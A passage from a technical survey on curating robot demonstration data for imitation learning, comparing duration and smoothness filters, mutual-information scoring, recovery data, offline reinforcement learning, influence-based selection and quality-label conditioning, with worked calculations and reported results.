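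The recordings suggest why. In a typical failure the arm hovers in one place while the gripper opens and closes without result, and a smooth curve follows that easily. A successful grasp needs a large, committed movement that the curve follows less well. One failure scored 0.042 and one success 0.144, where lower is supposed to be better. (Bassi reimplemented the score from its description, so the original code might behave differently.)

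The effect of selecting by low jerk also depended on the policy. It made no clear difference to behaviour cloning, but it raised a diffusion policy's success rate to 21%, compared with 12% for a random half. In Bedi's bowl experiment, too, recognising bad demonstrations more accurately did not always lead to a better policy. The most accurate score, at 80.4%, led to a policy with 13.3% success, while a score with 63.8% accuracy led to one with 90.0%. Only 16 of Bedi's 80 demonstrations were good and the filters kept 60, so at least 44 bad ones always remained. The result may depend heavily on that unusual mixture.

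### Mutual information

DemInf doesn't look at smoothness. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, score a demonstration by how much it contributes to the mutual information between states and actions:

$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A\mid S)$$

$H(A)$, the entropy of the actions, measures how varied they are overall. $H(A\mid S)$ measures how unpredictable they are once the state is known. Suppose a robot can turn left or right, and the object is on the left half the time. An operator who always turns towards the object has $H(A)=1$ bit and $H(A\mid S)=0$, so the mutual information is one bit. An operator who always turns left has zero mutual information, as does one who turns at random.

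Hejna and colleagues estimate this from a few hundred demonstrations. They first train neural networks that compress states and actions into short lists of numbers. For each time step, they find the distance to its nearest neighbours, the steps most similar in both state and action. They then count how many other steps lie within that distance in state alone, and again in action alone. If similar states go with very different actions, the nearest neighbours are far away, so the count of similar states is high and the step gets a low score. The demonstration's score is the average over its steps.

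With camera images as input, filtering by DemInf improved success on RoboMimic's Can task by more than ten percentage points over training on all the data, and DemInf was the only method in the comparison that helped on Square. On a real Franka robot arm, the researchers mixed good demonstrations with an equal number of deliberately poor ones. Training on the half that DemInf selected worked better than training on a random half in both tasks. In the harder task, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the data did slightly better than training on DemInf's selection. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the policy needed the extra demonstrations, even poor ones, to learn to interpret the images. Each real-robot result comes from only 15 trials, and the poor demonstrations were much longer than the good ones, so filtering by duration alone might have found them too.

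DemInf can in principle detect a fault that does not affect a demonstration's duration. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* gives the example of an operator who closes the gripper after looking from the side, while the only recorded camera is in front and its view is blocked. The demonstration may be fast and smooth, but the recording doesn't show what the operator saw, so the model cannot learn when to close the gripper. In DemInf's terms, the action is unpredictable given the state.

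Some necessary actions are also hard to predict. In good Square demonstrations, the score is lowest around the grasp because the exact moment the gripper closes varies. Hejna and colleagues therefore remove whole demonstrations and never single steps, since removing low-scoring steps could delete the grasp itself. A long pause can wrongly improve a demonstration's score because a robot that stands still is very predictable, whereas a time filter would penalize the pause. Hejna and colleagues recommend cutting out pauses and checking that every demonstration succeeds before using DemInf.

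## What slow and failed robot demonstrations contribute

Filters on time and smoothness tend to remove demonstrations in which something went wrong and the operator had to fix it. These demonstrations are worse performances, but a trained policy makes mistakes too, and if it was trained only on clean demonstrations, its training data had no examples of how to fix them.

### How small errors compound

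Behaviour cloning trains a policy on the states that demonstrators reached, but at test time the policy's own actions determine which states it reaches. Suppose the gripper stops a centimetre short of a can. If every demonstrator reached the can cleanly, the data contains no very similar state, so the policy must partly extrapolate to choose its next action. A wrong action takes the arm to a state even less like the training data, where the next action is likely to be worse.

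A simple calculation shows how this depends on the length of the task. Say the policy has a chance $\varepsilon$ of going wrong at each of $T$ steps and never gets back on course. A mistake at step $t$ spoils the $T-t$ steps that remain, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about

$$\varepsilon\,[(T-1)+(T-2)+\dots+1] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\,T^2$$

If a policy makes one mistake per thousand steps and can't recover, it loses about 5 steps on a 100-step task and about 20 on a 200-step task. If it could get back on course within ten steps, it would lose only about 2 steps on the 200-step task, and the loss would grow in proportion to the task's length instead of its square.

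Belkhale and colleagues prove a more general bound. Let $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ be the distributions of states that the policy and the demonstrator visit over $H$ steps, and let $\delta_t$ be the average difference between their actions at step $t$. Measuring differences by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, they show that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)\ \le\ \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\,\delta_t$$

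Early differences get the most weight because they can affect the most later steps. The weights add up to $H(H+1)/2$, which again grows roughly as $H^2$, and dividing by $H$ gives an average per step. However, $\delta_t$ refers to states that the trained policy visits, whereas the cloning loss covers only states that the demonstrators visited, so a policy can have a very low training loss and still perform badly.

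The bound also gives a decent reason to prefer fast demonstrations. Halving $H$ roughly halves the right-hand side, as long as the fast demonstrator's actions are no harder to copy at each step. If they are more than twice as hard to copy, the advantage disappears. Belkhale and colleagues therefore call length a crude measure of quality, but one that often correlates with success.

The classic remedy is DAgger, a 2011 algorithm. The policy acts, an expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the policy is retrained on the original data plus the new labels. People find it awkward to label actions for a robot they aren't controlling, so in HG-DAgger, a 2019 variant, a person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble.

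### A missed grasp and a second try

An ordinary demonstration sometimes contains the same kind of information by accident. Suppose an experienced operator usually moves the can to its bin in 140 steps. On one attempt the gripper closes beside the can, and the operator opens it, backs away, lines it up again and succeeds, which takes another 70 steps. At 210 steps, the recording fails the 200-step cut-off from the previous section. The extra movement also lengthens the path, and the changes of direction add jerk. DemInf might give the recording a lower score too, since the gripper closes and opens in nearly the same place. Yet this could be the only demonstration in the dataset that shows how to recover from a missed grasp.

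The difficulty is that behaviour cloning copies the miss as well as the recovery. Suppose a policy trained on clean data misses 10% of its grasps and never recovers. Now add demonstrations in which a share $q$ of all grasps are misses followed by a second try. The new policy copies those misses on top of its own, and recovers from a miss with probability $r$. Its failure rate is then about

$$(0.10+q)(1-r)$$

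If 5% of the grasps in the data are misses, the messy data helps as long as the policy recovers more than a third of the time. If 40% are misses, the policy has to recover more than 80% of the time. These thresholds treat the recovery rate, $r$, as fixed, although more examples of recovery should raise it. Cutting out the misses and keeping the recoveries reduces the share of misses, $q$, to zero, so any ability to recover is a gain.

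### Collecting recoveries on purpose

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, record recoveries without the mistakes that led to them. They first train a policy on ordinary full demonstrations. An operator with virtual-reality controllers then watches the policy work and takes over when failure looks imminent. The operator must move the robot back to a familiar position (the recovery) and then complete the current part of the task (the correction), which ends the episode. A heatmap on the operator's screen shows where the grippers spent their time in the original demonstrations. The researchers add only the operator's part of the episode to the training data, or the whole episode if the policy finished the task without help. They then retrain the policy and repeat the process for several rounds.

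A two-armed robot trained this way hung a shirt on a rack in 78.3% of 60 trials, using five hours of data. ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier system, reached 75% on a similar task with 5,345 expert demonstrations, or about 89 hours. The comparison is rough because the robots and policies differed. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues found that their method was at least twice as data-efficient as collecting more full demonstrations, and that it also beat HG-DAgger-style interventions.

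Some of the advantage over HG-DAgger comes from ending the episode after each intervention, which improved results in a simulated assembly task even without the rule about recovering first. With that rule, operators recorded one or two frames of correction for every frame of recovery, compared with three to ten without it.

Recoveries help because a second attempt at a failed part can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task. Hanging the shirt has five parts. If each part succeeds 60% of the time and the policy gets one attempt at each, the task succeeds 8% of the time. If the policy can always return to a familiar position and attempts are independent, one retry per part raises this to 42% and two retries to 72%. Hu and colleagues argue that returning is usually easier to learn than the task itself, since there are many acceptable positions to return to but only a few ways for a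 hanger to enter a collar.

A policy that retries also takes longer. In the simulated task, the successful runs of the policy trained on recoveries were the longest on average, while those of the policy trained on full demonstrations had the shortest median length. But a long run doesn't necessarily include a recovery. In one long successful run, the policy trained on full demonstrations kept pushing with excessive force until the part went in. Hu and colleagues report that success rose with the number of recoveries per run over successive rounds of training. Later rounds had more data of every kind, so this correlation doesn't isolate the effect of recovering.

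Existing datasets contain few recoveries. In a 1% sample of DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, Hu and colleagues found at least one recovery in 3.68% of episodes and at least one correction in 16.58%. A filter that removes a few odd-looking episodes from such a dataset could easily remove most of the recoveries. A filter based on progress would also penalise recoveries, because they move the robot away from the goal.

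Simulation can produce examples of recovery from mistakes with fewer human demonstrations. *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single demonstration, varies its movements in simulation and keeps the variations that succeed. It then scores these by how far they stray from the original, penalising both near-copies and extreme detours, so the selection favours trajectories that go moderately wrong and then recover. On a task of rotating a box with two arms, this raised success from 38% to 93% in simulation and from 35% to 82% on real robots, compared with data that varied only the starting positions.

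### Varied states and consistent actions

These results might suggest that a dataset should contain as many unusual states as possible. In 2023, Belkhale and colleagues tested that idea by adding random noise to scripted demonstrations in two ways. In one version, the noise disturbed the environment, and the script responded to each disturbance with its usual action. In the other, they added noise to the script's own actions. They matched the amounts of noise so that both versions covered the same range of states.

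Disturbing the environment usually improved the cloned policy. On the square-nut task, it helped until the noise spread the data too thinly. Noise in the actions was moderately worse than an equivalent disturbance to the environment with a large dataset, and much worse with a small one. A policy can average out random errors if it has many examples of similar states, but not if it has only two or three.

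An unusual state is useful if the demonstrator responds to it in a sensible, repeatable way. An operator who calmly steers the arm back after it is knocked sideways produces good training data, while one whose hand wanders for just as long produces mostly noise, so duration alone can't distinguish the two recordings. In a simple navigation task, disturbing the environment made the policy much more tolerant of noisy actions.

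### Reinforcement learning from non-expert data

Even an aimless demonstration records what happens when the robot pushes an object. Behaviour cloning cannot use that information without also training the robot to copy the push. Offline reinforcement learning can, because it estimates from recorded data which actions lead to reward.

*Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called RISE, which gives every step of an expert demonstration a reward of 1 and every step of any other recording a reward of 0. A network then learns the value of each action, meaning the future reward it can lead to, with later rewards counting for less. If reaching an expert state is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9, an action three steps away is worth 0.73 and one ten steps away is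 worth 0.35. An action that moves an object towards the expert's starting region therefore gets a high value, even if the person recording it was only playing and then pushed the object away again.

A second network clones all the data, good and bad, and proposes several actions. The robot carries out the one with the highest value. Plain cloning doesn't choose among actions by value, so if the recordings contain ten pushes in the wrong direction for every push in the right one, a cloned policy mostly pushes in the wrong direction.

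To get back to an expert state, the robot may have to follow part of one recording and then part of another. But two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state, and the cloning network tends to propose only the actions recorded at each state. RISE therefore penalises sharp changes in the network's behaviour between similar states, and allows an action recorded at one step to be used at other steps with similar camera images.

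The extra data was either undirected play or failed and clumsy attempts at the task. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the tasks. ILID is a filter that adds only the stretches of non-expert data that overlap with expert states.

| Extra data | Task | Clone expert data only | Clone everything | ILID | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | Square peg (simulated) | 18.7 | 0.0 | 35.3 | 50.7 |
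| Play | Piece assembly (simulated) | 14.7 | 2.0 | 43.3 | 70.7 |
| Play | Threading (simulated) | 17.3 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 22.7 |
| Play | Lampshade (real) | 17.5 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 82.5 |
| Poor attempts | Mug clean-up (simulated) | 31.3 | 32.7 | 24.7 | 40.7 |
| Poor attempts | Square peg (simulated) | 8.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 56.0 |
| Poor attempts | Table leg (real) | 25.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 |

RISE had the highest success rate in all eleven comparisons that Huang and colleagues ran, though its lead was sometimes smaller than the spread between training runs. The tests with play data started from a wider range of positions than the expert demonstrations covered, which favours a method that learns to return to the positions they did cover.

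Cloning all the data did worse than cloning only the expert data in five of the eleven comparisons, better in five and the same in one. In all three simulated tasks with poor attempts, cloning everything did slightly or much better, although Huang and colleagues write that imitating a mixture of good and poor data causes a considerable drop. One plausible reason is that a failed attempt still consists largely of movements towards the goal, whereas play has no goal.

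Failed test runs can serve as extra data too. Huang and colleagues added a policy's successful runs to the expert data and its failures to the non-expert data, then retrained. After two rounds, the success rate had risen from 26.3% to 49.0% on piece assembly and from 20% to 60% on the lampshade task, with no new human demonstrations.

*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives failures a narrower role. Its system splits a task into subgoals, and a planner learns from successful and failed recordings how likely each subgoal is to lead to success. A separate policy carries out the chosen plan. The planner can therefore learn that a certain grasp tends to fail, while the robot does not learn to perform that grasp.

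### Estimating training value from test runs

Anyone who stays with behaviour cloning still has to decide which demonstrations to keep. The filters that need more compute first train a policy on all the demonstrations and then check what it learned.

*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) introduces Demo-SCORE, which looks for strategies that work for people but not for the robot. A person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, but a robot copying this may drop it. The method runs the policy at several points during its training and labels each run as a success or failure. A small classifier learns to predict from a single state whether the run will succeed. The method then averages these predictions over each demonstration's states and drops demonstrations that score below a threshold. Fewer than 100 test runs can be enough. Policies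 retrained on the remaining demonstrations succeeded 15 to 35 percentage points more often than policies trained on all the data.

This approach may undervalue recoveries. If the first policy always fails after a missed grasp, the classifier learns that the state after a missed grasp predicts failure. A demonstration of how to recover from that state has to pass through it, so it scores lower.

CUPID, the influence method of Agia and colleagues, estimates how much each step of a demonstration contributed to each action in a test run. It then adds up these contributions, counting those to successful runs as positive and those to failed runs as negative. The rankings of demonstrations stabilized after 25 to 50 test runs on two simulated tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder two-arm task. Scoring takes about as much computation as training the policy, in addition to the work of training the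 first policy and running the tests.

Agia and colleagues compared the methods on a task of taking a book off a shelf. If another book lay on top, the robot had to pull the target vertically; otherwise it could pull horizontally. Most of the demonstrations with a white background showed the horizontal pull, so the policy learned to associate white with pulling horizontally and often made the upper book fall. It succeeded 44% of the time. DemInf scored the horizontal demonstrations higher because they varied less, and brought almost no improvement. The researchers' own version of Demo-SCORE seems to have linked failure to the stacked book, which appeared in the failed runs, instead of to the background. CUPID removed horizontal pulls with a white background, which were fine individually but too numerous in the dataset, and the success rate rose to 84%.

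Human grades can be similarly misleading. Agia and colleagues removed RoboMimic demonstrations, starting with those that human graders had labeled worst. The average grade of the remaining demonstrations rose steadily, but the policies got worse on two of the three tasks. They also report that selecting demonstrations by intuitive quality measures sometimes led to worse policies than selecting at random.

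Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, replace the test runs with a small set of good demonstrations, usually 10 or 20. Their method, QoQ, computes the loss gradient for each recorded step. Writing $g$ for this gradient scaled to length 1, and $V$ for the set of good examples, the score is

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\in V}\ g(s',a')\cdot g(s,a)$$

QoQ scores a step highly if training on it would make the model better at predicting at least one step in the good set. It takes the maximum instead of the average so that a useful reaching movement doesn't score lower for being irrelevant to grasping. It then averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the best demonstrations whole, because choosing steps individually gave too many grasps and too few approaches. To save computation, it uses only some of the network's layers and compresses the gradients.

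The RoboMimic can set has 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations, and the shorter ones are mostly failures. When QoQ filtered this set, 99.4% of the time steps it kept came from successes. The resulting policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, against 76.0% for the better of two filters that choose data by its similarity to good demonstrations. In a real grasping task, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. In another experiment, the robot had to move a banana after training on demonstrations with four other objects. It succeeded 93.3% of the time when trained on the half of the data that QoQ chose. With the data chosen by one of the similarity filters, it succeeded 20% of the time, which was worse than using all the data.

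Lee and colleagues did not compare QoQ with a random subset, and in the tests with failures they set the number of demonstrations to keep equal to the number of successes, which builders often don't know. QoQ may also give a low score to a useful step that resembles none of the good examples, such as recovering from a missed grasp when no example includes one. Lee and colleagues show that test runs can replace the good examples, with failed runs counting against the demonstrations that resemble them. Five successful and fifteen failed runs were enough to improve a policy for opening a cabinet.

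### Why CUPID fell below no filtering

In the spectral-power comparison from the previous section, CUPID's selections gave slightly worse policies on average than no filtering. This partly fits Agia and colleagues' own results, because the comparison removed half of the data on every task, including the square-nut task, where they had found that removing almost any demonstration makes the policy worse.

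The losses on Layman2, the dataset from non-experts, are harder to explain. One of its trial-and-error demonstrations may contain both the actions that cause a failure and the actions that correct it, but CUPID gives each demonstration only one score. The scores are also noisy when there are few test runs, and data this messy may need more than 100 runs. A weak starting policy isn't enough to explain the losses, because CUPID worked in the recycling-bin experiment, where the first policy always failed, and it helped in the one Layman2 setting where the first policy succeeded only 5% of the time.

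Agia and colleagues got their best results on mixed-quality data from an even blend of influence and a quality score. So the two sets of experiments agree, at least, that a general measure of quality is useful when much of the data is clumsy.

### When clumsy data dominates

In one of Agia and colleagues' experiments, retries did harm. A robot had to tie a rope around a cleat in a figure of eight, and its 160 demonstrations were split equally into four tiers of quality. The best demonstrations progressed at a constant rate without errors, while the lower tiers progressed unevenly and included retries and recoveries. CUPID raised the success rate by 38% on average by favouring the cleaner demonstrations, and adding the quality score raised it further.

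These retries differ from the ones Hu and colleagues collected. The rope demonstrations contain the operators' mistakes as well as the recoveries, and the lower tiers make up much of the data, so $q$ in the calculation above is large. The policy may also make different mistakes from the operators, in which case the recoveries may start from states it seldom reaches. Similarly, in Sojib and Begum's experiment with lay users, replacing a fifth of an expert dataset with clumsy successes was enough to ruin a policy.

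Poor demonstrations can still hurt a more capable learner. The recurrent policies on RoboMimic did benefit from the worst operators' data. But π0, a large pretrained robot policy, did better when Agia and colleagues fine-tuned it on the rope and recycling-bin demonstrations that CUPID had chosen for a much smaller model. Pretraining on a great deal of other robot data had not prevented the bad demonstrations from hurting its performance.

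## Labelling weak robot demonstrations instead of removing them

Conditioning keeps weak demonstrations in the training data and labels them as weak, so that a policy can learn from them without copying their faults. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) introduces a general-purpose robot policy trained this way. Its training data includes failures, clumsy successes and recordings of earlier policies, with labels that describe how each episode went.

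Without labels, a policy trained on squared error averages demonstrators who disagree, as with the obstacle in the first section. If half the operators move the gripper 2 cm per step and half move it 1 cm, labelling their demonstrations "fast" and "slow" lets the policy learn both speeds and produce 2 cm on request. For any label $c$, the disagreement term from the first section splits in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}[a\mid s] = \mathbb{E}_c\,\mathrm{Var}[a\mid s,c] + \mathrm{Var}_c\,\mathbb{E}[a\mid s,c]$$

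The first part is the disagreement among demonstrations with the same label. The second is the gap between the labels' average actions, which disappears once the model receives the label. Filtering out the slow half also removes this gap, but the model then loses anything it could have learned from those demonstrations about objects and how they move.

### The labels in π0.7

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, add three labels to the model's text prompt:

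- **Speed** is the episode's length in time steps, in bins 500 steps wide. An episode of between 1,750 and 2,250 steps gets the label 2000. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps per second, so a bin covers ten seconds.
- **Quality** is a score from 1 to 5 for the whole episode, given by human annotators.
- **Mistake** records whether the robot did something wrong in the current segment, such as missing a grasp. This also comes from human annotators.

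The mistake label suits the missed grasps described in the previous section because it applies to only part of an episode. If annotators mark the miss but not the second try, the policy can learn to recover without learning to miss.

During training, Ai and colleagues drop all three labels from 15% of the examples and also drop each label separately 5% of the time, so the model also learns to act with some or all of the labels missing. If these omissions are independent, about 73% of examples keep all three. At run time, the quality label is always 5 and the mistake label always "false". The speed label is set to the 15th percentile of episode length for the task, which is shorter than about 85% of the recordings. There would be fewer training examples for an even shorter length.

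The unlabelled examples also allow a technique called classifier-free guidance, which Ai and colleagues use on difficult tasks. The model compares its predictions with and without the labels and exaggerates the difference. In effect, it chooses actions with a probability proportional to

$$\pi(a\mid s,c)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s,c)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is between 1.3 and 2.2. With $\beta = 1.3$, an action that is twice as likely with the labels as without them gets about 2.5 times the weight it would otherwise have. This favours whatever distinguishes fast, highly rated episodes from the rest, including any side effects of speed.

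π0.7 did better than a version without the labels on tasks such as making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, especially in successes per hour. It also did better than a version trained without recordings of robots working autonomously. Those recordings include runs by specialist policies the company had trained on single tasks with reinforcement learning, so some of the extra data was very good. Labels can help a model reproduce the best behaviour in mixed data as well as avoid the worst.

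### Laundry and air fryers

Ai and colleagues compared labelling with filtering on demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human operators' data by fold quality and speed, and made four training sets from the top 30%, the top 50%, the top 80% and all of it. They trained two models from scratch on each set, one with the labels and one without. Models trained without labels could get worse as the sets included more lower-ranked demonstrations, but those trained with labels kept improving, even though the average quality of the data fell.

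So the weaker demonstrations had training value that plain imitation could not use. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the three labels. The speed label is based on episode length, which can be recorded without annotators, while the other two labels need them. Training a model with only the speed label would have shown how much the annotators' work added. The experiment also didn't include random subsets of equal size, although if adding lower-ranked data makes a model worse, that suggests the ranking carried real information.

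In a second experiment, Ai and colleagues tested coverage by training one model without the 20% of their robot data that had the greatest diversity of tasks, and another without a random 20%. They tested both models on short tasks for which they had collected no data, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping headphones. The model without the most diverse data did significantly worse on all of them. A filter for fast, polished demonstrations could do similar damage if operators have had less practice at unusual tasks, but the experiment didn't test such a filter.

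Even a few recordings may matter. With step-by-step spoken instructions, π0.7 could put a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task missing from its robot data. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two of its own episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some data from the public DROID collection. Pretraining on web data probably helped too, so the importance of the two episodes is unknown. But a filter could delete them without visibly changing the dataset's averages.

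### One score used three ways

Yan and colleagues compared labelling with filtering and weighting on their benchmark, AXIS-Bench. They pretrained three robot policies on 5,000 simulated demonstrations by crowdsourced operators, about 35 hours of data. They then fine-tuned each policy on 354 demonstrations of 24 target tasks and tested it 50 times per task. For each policy, every method started with the same demonstrations and used the same number of training updates.

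Quality here means progress towards the goal, which they measured in two ways. The object-centred score is

$$r = 0.8\,p + 0.2\,(1-\tanh 5d)$$

where $p$ is the fraction of the task completed and $d$ is the distance from the gripper to the object. The approach-aware score gives up to 0.5 for reaching the object, 0.1 for touching it and up to 0.4 for the progress that follows. Suppose the gripper starts 40 cm away and moves 10 cm closer. With distances in metres, the object-centred score rises by only 0.012, while the approach-aware score rises by about 0.125. The first score can therefore hardly tell a purposeful reach from a pause. This matters mostly when scoring short segments, because a whole demonstration's score is the fraction of its time steps followed by any progress at all, however small.

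Three people marked the unproductive stretches in 50 demonstrations. The rank correlation with their judgements was 0.61 for the object-centred score and 0.53 for the approach-aware one, but with only 50 demonstrations this gap could easily be chance. The approach-aware score was still the more dependable filter. It beat random selection in all four comparisons, while the object-centred score did worse than random in the X-VLA comparison described in the first section.

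The best-supported result for conditioning comes from giving each whole demonstration an approach-aware label from 1 to 5. The table shows success rates for the first training run, then the mean relative gain over three runs with its standard deviation.

| Policy | No labels | Labels | Relative gain, first run | Relative gain, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.42% | 58.00% | 1% | 4% ± 6% |
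| SmolVLA | 5.08% | 8.83% | 74% | 23% ± 45% |
| X-VLA | 25.75% | 27.83% | 8% | 6% ± 5% |

The 74% gain is a rise from 61 successes to 106 in 1,200 trials, and the policy nearly always fails either way. The gain shrank to 23% over three runs, with a very wide spread. Across the nine pairs of runs, labelling did better in six, tied in one and did worse in two.

Some of the gain may come from the presence of a tag rather than from the quality information in the labels. The labelled policies also saw the tag 5 on every fine-tuning demonstration and again at test time. Yan and colleagues gave the same constant tag, which can't distinguish better demonstrations from worse ones, to policies whose pretraining had no labels. X-VLA's success rose by 1.75 points, most of the 2.08-point gain in the table. SmolVLA's rose by 0.83 points, out of a gain of 3.75, and π0.5's fell slightly. In all three X-VLA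 runs, the labelled policy did better without the tag at test time.

No method was best for every model. On average, SmolVLA did best with labels. X-VLA did better with filtering than with labels in all four settings that Yan and colleagues tried. For π0.5, labels and weights worked about equally well, and filtering did worse.

Labelling usually worked better on whole demonstrations and filtering on short segments, with exceptions to both. With the object-centred score, π0.5 did 3.92 points better with segment labels than with whole-demonstration labels, and X-VLA did 4.67 points better when the filter selected whole demonstrations rather than segments. Segment filters may usually do better partly because they keep data from more demonstrations. On X-VLA, a random half of the segments beat a random half of the demonstrations by 3.58 points, presumably for this reason.

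On a real robot arm, pretraining on 19,250 simulated demonstrations raised π0.5's success rate on ten tasks from 9.6% to 31.7%. Adding labels raised it to 32.5%, a gain of two successes in 240 trials.

### Unreliable labels

Labels can also be wrong. Suppose only a fifth of the demonstrations are good and annotators mislabel 20% of all demonstrations. Of every 100 demonstrations, 16 are good and labelled good, and another 16 are bad but labelled good. A policy conditioned on the "good" label then imitates a mixture that is half bad. A filter that used the same labels would keep the same mixture.

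Xia, Ren and colleagues (*Robo-ValueRL*, 2026) measured the effect of unreliable labels on two real-robot tasks. They trained a model to estimate progress from camera images, then labelled each action as low, neutral or high quality according to how the estimate changed. They kept the robot demonstrations the same and varied how many past images the estimator could see.

| Past images | Stages ranked correctly | Response to errors | Chip insertion | Block disassembly |
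|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 35.2 | 28% | 44% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 41.1 | 46% | 60% |
| 30 | 95.1% | 35.8 | 30% | 42% |

All three estimators ordered the stages of a task correctly about equally often. The one given five past images lowered its estimate more sharply when something went wrong, and its labels produced much better policies. A builder who checked only whether the estimates rose over a successful demonstration would probably have missed this difference.

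Even accurate labels can make a policy worse at some steps. Xia and colleagues tried a strict rule that labelled only the top 30% of actions as good, judged by progress over a short window. Compared with plain cloning, this reduced errors while inserting the chip but increased failures earlier in the task. Human operators rarely miss a grasp, so plain cloning had already learned to grasp well, and the strict rule left fewer grasps labelled as good. A looser rule with a longer window worked better for taking blocks apart.

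One way to limit the damage is to give an empty label to actions whose quality is unclear, as *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) does. It also labels all human demonstrations as good, which is sensible if most of the weak data comes from robots but would hide the differences between operators that RoboMimic's grades record. The policy also has to respond to the label, and *ALIGN* (2026) treats estimating a label and expressing it to the policy as separate problems.

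### Cost and rare combinations

Unlike episode length, the quality and mistake labels in π0.7 require people to watch the recordings. One person could watch the 5,000 AXIS-Bench demonstrations in a week, but 10,000 hours of recordings would take about five years of full-time work. Yan and colleagues avoid this by computing progress automatically, but their formulas use exact object positions and contacts from a simulator, which a camera does not record.

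The bin width also has to suit the task. The 500-step bins in π0.7 are reasonable for peeling vegetables, where the paper's example prompt specifies a length of 8,000 steps. On RoboMimic's Can task, they would do little more than separate demonstrations under 250 steps from longer ones.

Each label and each combination of labels also needs enough examples. Suppose a task has 200 demonstrations, and 15% are as fast as the requested speed and 20% have a quality score of 5. If speed and quality are unrelated, only about six demonstrations have both. The model can learn some of what is missing from other tasks and labels, but it then has to extrapolate to meet the request. On AXIS-Bench, π0.5 did worse with labels than without them at 1,000 and 2,500 demonstrations, and slightly better at 5,000. SmolVLA did better with labels at all three sizes, so there is no general minimum.

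### Speed and care in one label

Labelling keeps the careful demonstrations in the dataset, but asking the policy for speed can still make it careless. In the first section's worked example, skilled people are faster and careful people are slower. The table shows the average skill and care of the demonstrations that match each request, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Request | Skill | Care |
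|---|---|---|
| Fast (15th percentile of time) | +0.85 | −0.42 |
| Slow (85th percentile of time) | −0.85 | +0.42 |
| Fast, with a quality score typical of the top fifth | +1.41 | +0.57 |

With only a speed label, the builder has to choose between skilled but careless behaviour and careful but clumsy behaviour. A separate quality label solves this if annotators value care as much as skill, as the last row assumes. If they just give faster demonstrations higher scores, the quality label repeats the speed label and the result is again close to the first row. Ai and colleagues note that faster episodes often have fewer mistakes, which makes filtering easier but also means that their speed and quality labels overlap.

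A builder could check for this by counting the slow demonstrations with high quality scores. If there are almost none, either few demonstrations in the data are careful or the annotators are not rewarding care.

### Speed as a separate setting

The confusion between speed and care arises because different people recorded the fast and slow demonstrations. *TempoVLA* (Jing, Nie and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by playing the same demonstration at several speeds. To make a movement 1.5 times as fast, it adds up three consecutive actions and divides the total into two equal steps. It doesn't merge actions across a change of direction or a movement of the gripper's fingers. The speed given in the prompt then doesn't indicate who recorded the demonstration or how carefully.

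The researchers trained one policy at seven speeds on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 40 tasks. The table shows some of the results. A policy trained only at the original speed succeeded 96.7% of the time.

| Requested speed | Actual speed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 0.52× | 95.0% |
| 1× | 1× | 96.9% |
| 1.25× | 1.19× | 97.4% |
| 1.5× | 1.37× | 97.3% |
| 2× | 1.58× | 89.4% |

The policy can run about a third faster than its demonstrators without a drop in success rate. At the highest speed setting, it falls well short of the requested speed and fails more often. Jing and colleagues attribute the shortfall to extra corrective movements and to a robot controller that cannot keep up with the large steps at that setting.

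On a real arm, a policy trained at four speeds succeeded in 88% of 50 trials at the original speed, against 80% for a single-speed policy, a difference of only four trials. Success was highest, at 96%, when GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, watched the scene and chose the speed during the task. It mostly chose the original speed or 1.25 times that, and anticipated when the robot was about to touch something. The average speed was still 1.21 times the original.

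This method changes a demonstration's speed but not its quality, so missed grasps and wandering paths remain. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) points out that moving faster also changes accelerations and contact forces, so a policy that works at normal speed may fail at another. *SAIL* (2025) deals with this by slowing down for precise steps and speeding up elsewhere. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) has the policy propose actions at each available speed, then checks them against the robot's limits before choosing.

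Builders may not even need to retrain a policy to change its speed. *FreeSpeed* (2026) stretches or compresses the movements that a finished policy proposes. On four real tasks, it ran at between 0.38 and 1.97 times the normal speed and succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.8% for the unmodified policy. If that holds for other robots and tasks, builders won't need fast demonstrations to get a fast robot, and the case for filtering demonstrations by duration will depend on how well duration indicates skill.

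## Training on the longest answers in the Alpaca dataset

A program can count the length of a written answer in a fraction of a second, and length is the counterpart of a robot demonstration's duration. A time filter for robots drops the slowest demonstrations, but the best-known length filter for fine-tuning data keeps only the longest answers.

### A thousand answers out of 52,000

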